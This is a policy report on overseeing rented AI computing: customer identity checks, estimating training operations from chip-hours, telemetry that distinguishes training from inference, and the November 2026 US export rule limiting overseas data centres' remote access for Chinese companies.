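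The list also traces a company to the headquarters of its ultimate parent company, whereas the 25% test traces it to individual people. A company in Singapore owned personally by a Chinese citizen might therefore stay off the list, although the buyer would still have to refuse the company if it were a barred party.

### Identification duties in other countries

In April 2022, India's computer-security agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres and cloud providers to record customers' verified names and addresses, their ownership and their purpose in hiring the service. Providers must keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves. The order was a response to cyberattacks and applies regardless of how much computing power a customer rents.

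The European Union's AI Act requires a model's developer to notify the European Commission when training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Act does not require the cloud provider to file a separate report, which could expose a developer that breaks this rule.

Egan and Heim wanted the United States to persuade its allies to adopt matching checks, because customers could otherwise move to countries without them. In 2023 they expected Britain to be especially sensitive to the cost, and Japan to care more about national security than about the general safety of AI.

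### A new company orders 2,000 accelerators

Suppose a company registered in Delaware three months ago asks to rent 2,000 H100s from an American cloud provider for 180 days to train a customer service model. The American founder owns 40% of the company, and three foreign funds own 20% each. One investor owns all three funds and is secretly acting for a Chinese company on the Entity List.

At $5 per chip-hour, the order would cost about $43 million. Under Egan and Heim's assumptions, it would provide only an eighth of the computing power needed for 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At this rate, the customer would need almost two years to reach the 50% warning and nearly four to reach the threshold, so Egan and Heim's detailed checks would never begin. Because the order is well over 512 chips, the provider's sales staff would probably negotiate with the customer, but they might be mainly interested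 in whether it could pay.

The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to check the company regardless of the size of the order. The company is a US person because it was formed in Delaware. If the provider applied the 25% ownership threshold to each fund separately, it would find only the American founder, conclude that all the relevant owners were American, and end its checks. If it discovered that one foreign investor owned all three funds, it would have to collect his details and verify his identity. The provider still would not have to file a training report, because the planned model is too small.

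The provider could decide to run Egan and Heim's full set of checks anyway:

| Check | What the provider could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation papers | The company exists and is three months old | Who makes its decisions |
| Ownership | The founder's 40% and, with enough digging, the investor's 60% | The investor, if the funds conceal their owner |
| Sanctions and Entity Lists | Whether a named person or company is on them | A new company acting for one that is listed |
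| Source of money | The funds are paying most of the bill | Who gave the funds the money |
| Stated purpose | A claim to compare with later use | Whether the claim is true |
| Subletting | Any tenants the company admits to | Tenants it doesn't mention |
| Internet addresses | Where users appear to connect from | Their real location, if they hide it |

Several of these checks are weaker because the company is new. It has no earlier projects to make the order look unusual, and its name won't be on any list. The provider could compare it with other start-ups, but a genuine one with rich investors might look much the same.

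The money is probably the best place to start. A three-month-old company is unlikely to have earned $43 million, so the provider has good reason to ask who supplied it and to request the funds' ownership papers. If the investor's name is in the papers, the provider can investigate his connection to the Chinese company. If the funds refuse to share the papers, the unclear source of money would be a red flag under Egan and Heim's scheme, and the provider could withhold the chips until it got an answer.

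## Measuring and classifying what customers run

Suppose the provider accepts the new company's order for 2,000 H100s. The company said it would train a customer service model, and the provider can compare that claim with what the machines do. It can't read the company's code or data, but it can estimate how much arithmetic the machines performed and often tell whether they were training a model or running a finished one (inference).

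### What a provider can see from outside

Providers already collect most of the useful information, for billing and maintenance. The table below follows an inventory that Heim and colleagues based partly on six interviews with providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Information | Does the provider collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as names, payment cards and internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be |
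| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most arithmetic the customer could have done |
| Network layout, and data entering and leaving the cluster | Yes, to manage the network and sometimes for billing | Which machines could work together, and whether outside machines took part |
| Power draw, and traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the cluster healthy | How busy the machines are, and whether they share one job |
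| Processor and memory use inside each machine | Some providers do | How much arithmetic the chips did, and what kind of work it was |
| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | What the model is and what it learned from |

Providers promise not to open customers' files without permission unless the law compels them or the cluster would otherwise stop working properly. Processor and memory figures are less private, but Heim and colleagues warn that some could expose details of a customer's data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites researchers who recovered the design of a model, and even users' text, from indirect traces of a chip's activity. A provider that analysed such figures for a regulator would need to tell customers what it collects and how long it keeps the data.

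Very detailed monitoring also slows the job being monitored. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a method based on a debugging tool that adds at least 1,200% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take at least 13 hours. Rahman and Tajdari instead use readings that the chips produce anyway.

### Counting the operations

Developers covered by the EU's AI Act have to estimate how many operations they used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give them a formula that a cloud provider can use as well:

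**operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. A chip that runs all day can still fall far short of its peak because it has to wait for data to move through memory and for earlier calculations to finish. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put the usual range for training language models at 20 to 60%.

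Take a customer who trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and 30 days contain 2,592,000 seconds:

1,000 × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This is about a tenth of the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> in President Biden's revoked order.

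The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its bills, and can look up the peak speed. It may have to guess the utilisation and the number format, and both make a large difference. The next table shows the result for the same 1,000 chips and 30 days, in units of 10<sup>24</sup> operations:

| Utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| 40% | 1.03 | 2.05 |
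| 60% | 1.54 | 3.08 |
| 100% (theoretical maximum) | 2.56 | 5.13 |

Within the usual range of utilisation, the same bill could therefore represent from 0.5 to 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A provider can narrow this range by measuring processor use, but it can calculate the maximum from chip-hours alone, which is enough to rule out most customers.

The number format matters because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the European Commission counts every operation equally regardless of format. The H100's TPP is about the same in both formats. Training a given model on given data takes the same number of operations in either format, but about half the time with 8-bit numbers. If one chip handles several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest, which may exaggerate the total but is less likely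 to miss a large training run.

Near a threshold, a small error in an estimate can change whether a customer appears to have crossed it. If the customer rented 10,000 H100s for the 30 days and used 16-bit numbers, it would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 40% utilisation and fall just short at 39%. The Commission allows developers a 30% margin of error in their own estimates. A cloud provider knows less about the work than the developer does, so it would need to start asking questions well below the threshold.

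### Checking the total against the customer's account

Developers can also estimate the total from the model's design by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and by the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). Each token takes about six operations per parameter. Two are for the forward pass, which produces a prediction, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to correct it. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

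A provider can't see the number of parameters or tokens, but it can ask for these numbers and compare the answer with its own estimate. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. They suggest that regulators treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer has under-reported.

The new company's 2,000 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 180 days at 40% utilisation, roughly 160 times what the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example needed. The company might have an ambitious design or plan many experiments, but the provider would have good reason to ask why the company needed so much computing power for a customer service model.

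The provider's total also differs slightly from the total used for legal reporting. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer whose model may pose systemic risk counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private training data, including data it later discards. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only taught its staff something. The provider's total includes these too, so it is an upper limit on the reportable computing done on its machines. The developer's full reportable total could be higher if it did part of the training elsewhere.

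### How training differs from inference

A chip running a finished model makes only forward passes. During training, a chip also makes backward passes and then adjusts the model's parameters in an optimiser update. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this update was the most recognisable part of training. They expect its speed to depend on how fast the chip can move data through memory, not how fast it can calculate, so the chip's power draw briefly drops.

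Large training runs also look different across a whole cluster. Heim and colleagues expected a large run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little communication with the internet, whereas a service that answers users' questions has to exchange data constantly with computers outside the cluster.

Training and inference also differ in their electricity use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the machines' rated power unused at peak, because the machines peaked together, while inference left about 21%. These figures describe large groups of machines. A power meter for a whole building is much less specific, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it can't on its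 own distinguish AI training from heavy scientific work such as climate simulation.

### How accurately software can classify the work

Researchers have trained software to make these distinctions. They run known jobs, record the chips' readings and train the software to match patterns in the readings to kinds of work. They then test it on recordings they didn't use for training.

An early test used a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Heim and colleagues reported that software trained on it distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They doubted the software would do as well in a commercial cloud, because researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of machine and with fairly standard software.

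Rahman and Tajdari tested a broader range of equipment. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. The jobs included training and running language models, generating images, mining cryptocurrency and simulating physics. The researchers took nine readings from each chip once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and processor use. When nobody tried to disguise the work, the software correctly classified 98.2% of it as training or non-training. It recognised 98.9% of the training and mistook 3.06% of the other work for training.

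The software could also recognise training on chip models that were new to it, without adjustment, as long as it had learned from a representative range of others. It was less reliable when it had learned from only one chip model. Software that had learned from one data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on another, but software that had learned from one consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

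Gargiulo and Kulp instead measured power from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, taking 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 conditions without AI, including an idle chip. Software then separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models. Reducing the number of readings 256-fold made little difference, so a working monitor could probably take far fewer.

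A probe costs more to install than software that reads the chip's own sensors, but it is useful when the party doing the checking doesn't want to rely on those readings. A cloud provider checking a customer can generally trust them because it controls the machines, but a regulator checking the provider may not want to, because the provider's own software reports them. This matters most when the provider and the AI developer are the same company.

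Both 2026 experiments provide good evidence that ordinary training has a recognisable pattern, but much less evidence about commercial clouds, where thousands of customers run unfamiliar software. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machine had eight data-centre chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. In both experiments, some disguised training went undetected.

### How many innocent customers would be flagged

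Large training runs are rare, so even very accurate detection software would produce mostly false alarms. For example, a cloud provider might have 10,000 customers who rent accelerators, ten of whom are training a model large enough to report. If the provider checked every customer once with software that is right 99% of the time, both about those ten and about everyone else, it would correctly flag about ten customers and wrongly flag about 100.

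| Customers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 training a reportable model | About 10 | About 0 |
| 9,990 doing something else | About 100 | About 9,890 |

The software flags about 110 customers, and roughly 91% of them are innocent. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would flag about 316, and 97% of them would be innocent. Even these figures are optimistic, because their software detects training of any size and many customers lawfully train small models.

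Repeated checks make the problem worse. If the 99% software ran once a day and made its mistakes at random, an innocent customer would have a 26% chance of being flagged at least once in 30 days, and about 2,600 innocent customers would be flagged in that time. In practice, the mistakes wouldn't be random. The software would probably misread the same unusual jobs repeatedly, so it would flag fewer customers but flag some of them constantly.

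The provider can avoid most false flags by checking how many chips each customer rents before it checks the type of work. Suppose only 50 of the 10,000 customers rent enough chips to reach the reporting threshold, and all ten of the developers are among them. If the software checks only those 50, it should wrongly flag 1% of the other 40, which is less than one customer. Heim and colleagues recommend a filter of this kind. They also suggest that large customers declare what they plan to run, so that the provider can investigate if the software's result doesn't match.

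How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the provider responds to them. A hundred mistaken phone calls would be a nuisance, but the same number of mistaken shutdowns could ruin customers' work and the provider's reputation. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a report to a regulator. Because the software produces a probability, the provider can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability before it acts, but it will then miss more of the training it is looking for.

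Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raised false alarms. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, which partly fills that gap, although their software used eight other readings as well as power. Nobody appears to have published a rate for real customers in a commercial cloud.

### Where measurement becomes less reliable

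Developers can now spread training over several sites, so each site's records show only some of the chips and computation used. A provider that owns all the sites can add the records together, and heavy traffic leaving a cluster may indicate that machines elsewhere are taking part. Ansari notes that classification becomes less accurate when training is spread over several providers, who would have to link their records to see the whole job.

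Changes in how developers improve models may be a more serious difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores its answers, and training then makes the successful approaches more likely. The machines may spend much of their time generating answers, which is inference. Software that examines a few seconds at a time could correctly label most of the job as inference and still miss that the job is training a model. Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment doesn't test this, because none of its three training set-ups used reinforcement learning and every training recording included an optimiser update.

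A similar problem arises under the Commission's general rule that developers should count all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. That would seem to include the computing used to generate many of these answers. A provider that added up only the periods its software labelled as training would report too little. If it included all inference, it would also count the computing a developer uses to serve its own customers.

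Models can also produce better answers by computing for longer after they have been trained. Erben and colleagues say this has weakened the link between the computing used in the initial training and what a model can do. They add that some developers may move towards updating models continuously, so a training run would have no clear beginning or end. Both changes make the total number of operations a less useful guide to risk, even if providers count the operations accurately.

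One reply is that a check can be useful without perfect classification. Even if the software can't separate training from inference, the provider can use each customer's total computing use to identify the few near the thresholds and ask them to explain their work. This is a reasonable argument for using measurement to decide whom to question, but a much weaker one for letting software decide on its own who has broken a rule.

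### Confidential computing

Confidential computing makes it technically difficult for cloud providers to look at customers' data, which they already promise not to do. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do many server processors from AMD and Intel. A hospital can use confidential computing to analyse patients' records on a rented machine without trusting the cloud provider's staff.

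This protection prevents a provider from inspecting a suspicious job inside the protected area, and a government can't force the provider to hand over data it can't read. The provider can still count the chips and hours used, and it should still be able to measure the machines' power draw from outside.

The same hardware could also let a customer prove something about its work without revealing the rest, through a process called attestation. It might work as follows:

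1. The customer and the provider agree on a question, such as whether a training run used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
2. They agree on a small program that will answer it.
3. The program runs in the protected area alongside the customer's work, where it can see the code and data.
4. The hardware signs the answer, together with evidence of which program produced it.
5. The provider or a regulator checks the signature and learns only the answer.

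Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could use this method to show that it had run a particular safety test, or that it hadn't used a particular dataset. That would give providers information they can't get from power readings or bills. But when they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use, and researchers had done less work on checking training than on checking finished models. One proposed method for verifying training data still required the developer to share sensitive information with the verifier.

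Attestation also covers only the work the customer submits. Suppose the new company proves that it trained a customer service model with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Its machines could have performed about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in the same period, so the proof accounts for only a sixth of that capacity. The provider would still need an explanation for the rest, and it would notice the gap only because it had kept its own count.

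### Building the meter into the chip

A regulator that doesn't trust the provider could use a count from the chip itself. According to Ansari, the H100 already has internal counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the machine's owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores doing without trusted counters by timing how a chip responds to predetermined calculations and demands on its memory. The results can indicate whether the chip is busy with other work, but they reveal less about what that work is.

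Several researchers have proposed new circuits that would count operations securely, and some of the designs would stop the chip once it reached an authorised limit. Ansari thinks the circuits still need substantial research. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

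## Following computing power through overseas data centres and resellers

To find out who rented a machine, a regulator has to follow contracts that may run through several companies in several countries, because a secure meter inside a chip would count operations but not identify the customer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but they could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited how much computing power overseas data centres can provide to those companies without a licence.

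### Why the customer may not be the end user

Suppose an American company sells H100s to a server maker in Taiwan, which delivers them to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The operator leases the machines to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller rents 1,000 of the chips to a local software company, which uses them to train a model for a client in Shanghai.

Every contract in this hypothetical chain could be accurate, but only the software company is sure to know about the client in Shanghai, and it may lose the contract if it tells anyone.

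Ownership checks wouldn't help, because the software company may have no Chinese owners. They work better when the customer is a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, because the provider can trace the subsidiary to its parent. A provider therefore has to find out both who owns its customer and who the customer is working for. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) tells companies to ask who the contractual customer is and who ultimately benefits from the computing.

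### Renting chips that Chinese companies could not buy

BIS told cloud providers in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and reaffirmed this advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives only the results of its calculations.

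The advice became much more important once Chinese companies could no longer buy the chips. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the restrictions and required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't expressly address chips that a Chinese company would only rent. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there supplied computing power to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

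The best-known cases differ in what is alleged and how good the evidence is:

- iFlytek, a Chinese AI company on a US blacklist, used cloud providers and other intermediaries to rent access to Nvidia's A100, the chip that preceded the H100. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from a Washington think tank, describes this as a way around the restrictions.
- ByteDance, which created TikTok, was among the top customers of Oracle, Google and several other clouds, according to the chip analyst Dylan Patel. He said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. These are an analyst's claims, and renting was generally considered lawful.
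- Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, is a company that the US government has reportedly wanted to add to a list of restricted organisations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes this to the news site TechCrunch. A report that officials want to list a company is not a finding that it broke the law.

Renting differs from diversion, in which someone physically moves the chips to China or another barred destination. Inspectors can check for diversion by visiting a data centre and counting its chips. Chips rented to a Chinese company stay in the data centre, so an inspection can rule out diversion without showing who has been using the chips.

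### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. It set a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 advanced chips, for each middle-tier country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A single customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 chips, without a licence.

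The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and issued guidance instead. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*, one new red flag was supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS warned that such models might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier had to look into that possibility, but there was no limit on how much computing power a Chinese company could rent.

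### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Its text uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order changed the term, so the rule isn't limited to systems more capable than people.

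The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, when all of these conditions are met:

1. The chips are going to a data centre outside the United States.
2. The data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to certain companies. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips concerned.
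3. Those companies are headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, or have an ultimate parent company headquartered there. The 22 countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China.
4. The exporter knows this, or is aware of a high probability that it is true.

The same requirement applies to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country. BIS will judge each application individually, so the rule doesn't ban large rentals outright.

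The licence requirement also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS considers the change of use a transfer that needs a licence. The data centre's owner or operator has to apply, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers who ship without a licence must generally warn the recipient about this requirement.

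Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. If they miss the deadline, they face "future export restrictions", which could seriously threaten an operator that needs to keep buying new American chips.

Foreign manufacturers can't avoid the rule by building the chips into their own servers. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this exemption doesn't apply when a company knows that someone will use the chips for a restricted data-centre service.

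### How many chips make 12 million TPP

TPP is a chip's peak speed times the number of bits in each operation. The regulations count a multiply-accumulate step, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, as two operations. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

At that rate, 757 H100s have 11,984,824 TPP and 758 have 12,000,656, so the 758th chip passes the limit. Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers, as National Law Review's estimates show:

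| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia also sells racks of 72 B200s. Four racks total about 10.4 million TPP, which is under the limit, but adding a fifth would exceed it.

The formula for counting operations shows how much training a customer could do with this capacity. If 758 H100s run for a year with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation:

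758 × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.40 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This is about 126 times the computation needed for the European Commission's example of a 3.8-billion-parameter model. It is just below the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which a developer must notify the Commission, but the chips could pass that level in a little over six months using 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, they would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

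The new limit is therefore low compared with what developers use for the most powerful models. To reach Heim and Egan's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 60 days, a developer would need about 63 times as many H100s as BIS now allows without a licence. Their plan also restricted only organisations on the Entity List, whereas the November rule applies to every company headquartered in China. A provider could need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese carmaker for testing its designs, even if the carmaker never trains a large model.

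BIS chose a lower limit because it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. A few hundred chips could run a finished model for many users. A low limit also leaves less room for splitting. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit "notably low" and predicts that more companies will reach it than would have reached the Diffusion Rule's limit for small orders.

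### Why a limit on capacity is not a limit on use

Aggregate TPP measures how fast a group of chips could work, and doesn't depend on how long a customer rents them. Consider two Chinese companies that rent H100s at different overseas data centres, both at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers:

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,000 | 750 |
| Length of rental | One week | One year |
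| Aggregate TPP | 79.2 million | 11.9 million |
| Operations | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Above the capacity limit? | Yes | No |

The second company performs almost eight times as many operations as the first but stays under the limit. After three years it could have performed 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A limit on use would catch the second company but not the first.

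A capacity limit has practical advantages, though. The chip seller can calculate aggregate TPP from a list of chips before anyone has used them, without knowing their utilisation or number format. To enforce a limit on total operations, the seller would need the data centre's usage records. A capacity limit also makes it harder to finish a large training run quickly, which matters if the government aims to keep foreign developers behind American ones.

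### Splitting between data centres

BIS counts the capacity that a data centre provides to covered companies, and appears to add their rentals together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s from one data centre, the total would be 15.8 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence even though no single customer was near the limit.

The calculation also covers "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share resources and work as one. Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026) reports that WhiteFibre sells a service that connects two sites 83 kilometres apart and presents them to customers as a single cluster. More companies may do this, because a single site can run out of power or space. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) describes similar plans by Google and products that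 Cisco and Marvell are developing.

A digital connection can be enough to link data centres, so a cloud provider with many connected sites may have to count its Chinese customers across all of them. Morrison Foerster suggests that such providers consider moving these customers to separate capacity.

The provision makes it harder to split one training run between sites, because the machines have to exchange data and would probably count as linked. It does less to restrict other work, such as running separate experiments or finished models at each site. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s at each of four unconnected data centres with different owners. It would have 2,800 chips and 44.3 million TPP in total, but no data centre would exceed the limit. Each operator would see only the chips it rented out, just as each opioid distributor saw only its own deliveries to a pharmacy.

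### Checking the customer's customers

BIS now expects a chip seller to obtain information about the KYC checks its data-centre customers run on those who rent from them, and to be able to produce that information later. The checks must cover whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a renter.

If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation, and the seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping the chips. This is stricter than the January 2026 rule on selling chips to China, because missing information can now stop a sale to any country.

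This might help if the new company from earlier sections tried to rent its 2,000 H100s in Malaysia instead of the United States. The chips amount to 31.7 million TPP, well above the limit. If the three funds that hold 60% of the company wouldn't name the investor behind them, the data centre couldn't tell its chip supplier whether the customer had Chinese owners, and the supplier might have to stop the next delivery. If the investor provided convincing false papers, however, the data centre would pass them on in good faith and the supplier would probably have no reason to apply for a licence.

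Lawyers don't fully agree on which owners count under the rule. BIS's explanation refers to the headquarters of a company and of its ultimate parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the required checks seem to treat anyone who controls the company as a parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and includes companies owned or controlled by individuals in a covered country. The difference would matter to a Singapore company owned personally by an investor in Shanghai.

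The rule may also apply when no covered company rents computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS would require a licence if the exporter has reason to know that a customer elsewhere is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. This would cover the Singapore software company and its client in Shanghai. If the rule is read literally, it might also cover a start-up that rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand and sells a chatbot to a Chinese shop. The data centre would then have to know who its customer sells to as well as who owns it, and few customers are likely to volunteer that information.

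### The exception for recommendation systems

A data centre can provide more than 12 million TPP to covered companies without a licence if those companies use it only for "commercial recommender systems". These systems rank or suggest products or content, such as the next video on a social media app. The arrangement must be reported to BIS, and the exception doesn't cover systems that generate new content. BIS says recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

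The exception could let providers keep much of the business they would otherwise lose, but it may be hard to enforce. Recommender systems also need training, and a provider that can't read its customer's code may not be able to tell whether the customer is training a recommender system or a language model. A customer could also use the machines for permitted work during the day and prohibited work at night. Even a customer that follows the rule could run its recommendations on rented chips, freeing the chips it owns in China to train models.

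### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It considers these countries more likely than most to let chips be diverted, and can add others.

Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need this licence if the supplier reports each month what it shipped. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the TPP and the number of items. Over time, the reports should give BIS a record of the chips that American companies hold in the five countries.

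The exemption doesn't excuse American companies from the limit on remote access. For example, Microsoft could receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without the country licence, but it would still need permission to give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP there.

Holland & Knight also report a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. BIS's own summary, WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster name only the other five countries. Older US controls already required licences for most of the Middle East, and Morrison Foerster say that the new rule restores earlier requirements for several groups of countries. The provision for the Emirates may therefore amend these older controls.

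### Whether BIS can regulate a service

BIS now says that its October 2023 rule already covered some rentals. In its view, exporters sent chips "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or used more than half the total computing power of the data centre that housed them. It tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

This test differs from the new limit because it depends on the Chinese customer's share of the data centre:

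| Data centre | Rented to a Chinese company | Covered by the 2023 rule, as BIS reads it? | Above the 2026 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 (60%, or 9.5 million TPP) | Yes | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 (10%, or 15.8 million TPP) | No | Yes |

BIS's reading of the phrase is plausible, since a data centre built almost entirely to serve one Chinese company could reasonably be described as built for it. But BIS had told providers for years that they could rent out computing power without a licence. National Law Review ridicules the idea that the restriction had been there all along, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable". Companies that relied on the old advice now have to decide whether to report conduct they considered lawful.

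It is also unclear whether Congress has given BIS enough power for the new rule. BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS's case is strongest when someone ships a new chip, because that is a physical export and US rules have long allowed officials to restrict exports based on their intended use.

The case is weaker for a foreign data centre that already owns its chips and only changes customers, because the chips don't move and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to describe the change of use as a transfer. WilmerHale find the 90-day requirement for existing services especially unclear, since BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. They also point to disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing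 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of this dispute. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. BIS had supported the bill, and critics can cite that support as evidence that the agency didn't think existing law was sufficient.

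Republican senators David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons backed a Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill still hadn't become law when WilmerHale wrote about the new rule in mid-November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

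The bill could also address a gap in the November rule, which doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company that loses access to 2,000 H100s in Malaysia could try to rent the same number in Virginia, because chips installed there have never been exported. The 2024 proposal, apparently never finalised, would have required American providers to identify such a customer. Rules against dealing with listed organisations still apply, but most Chinese companies aren't listed.

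### Checks by host countries and chip makers

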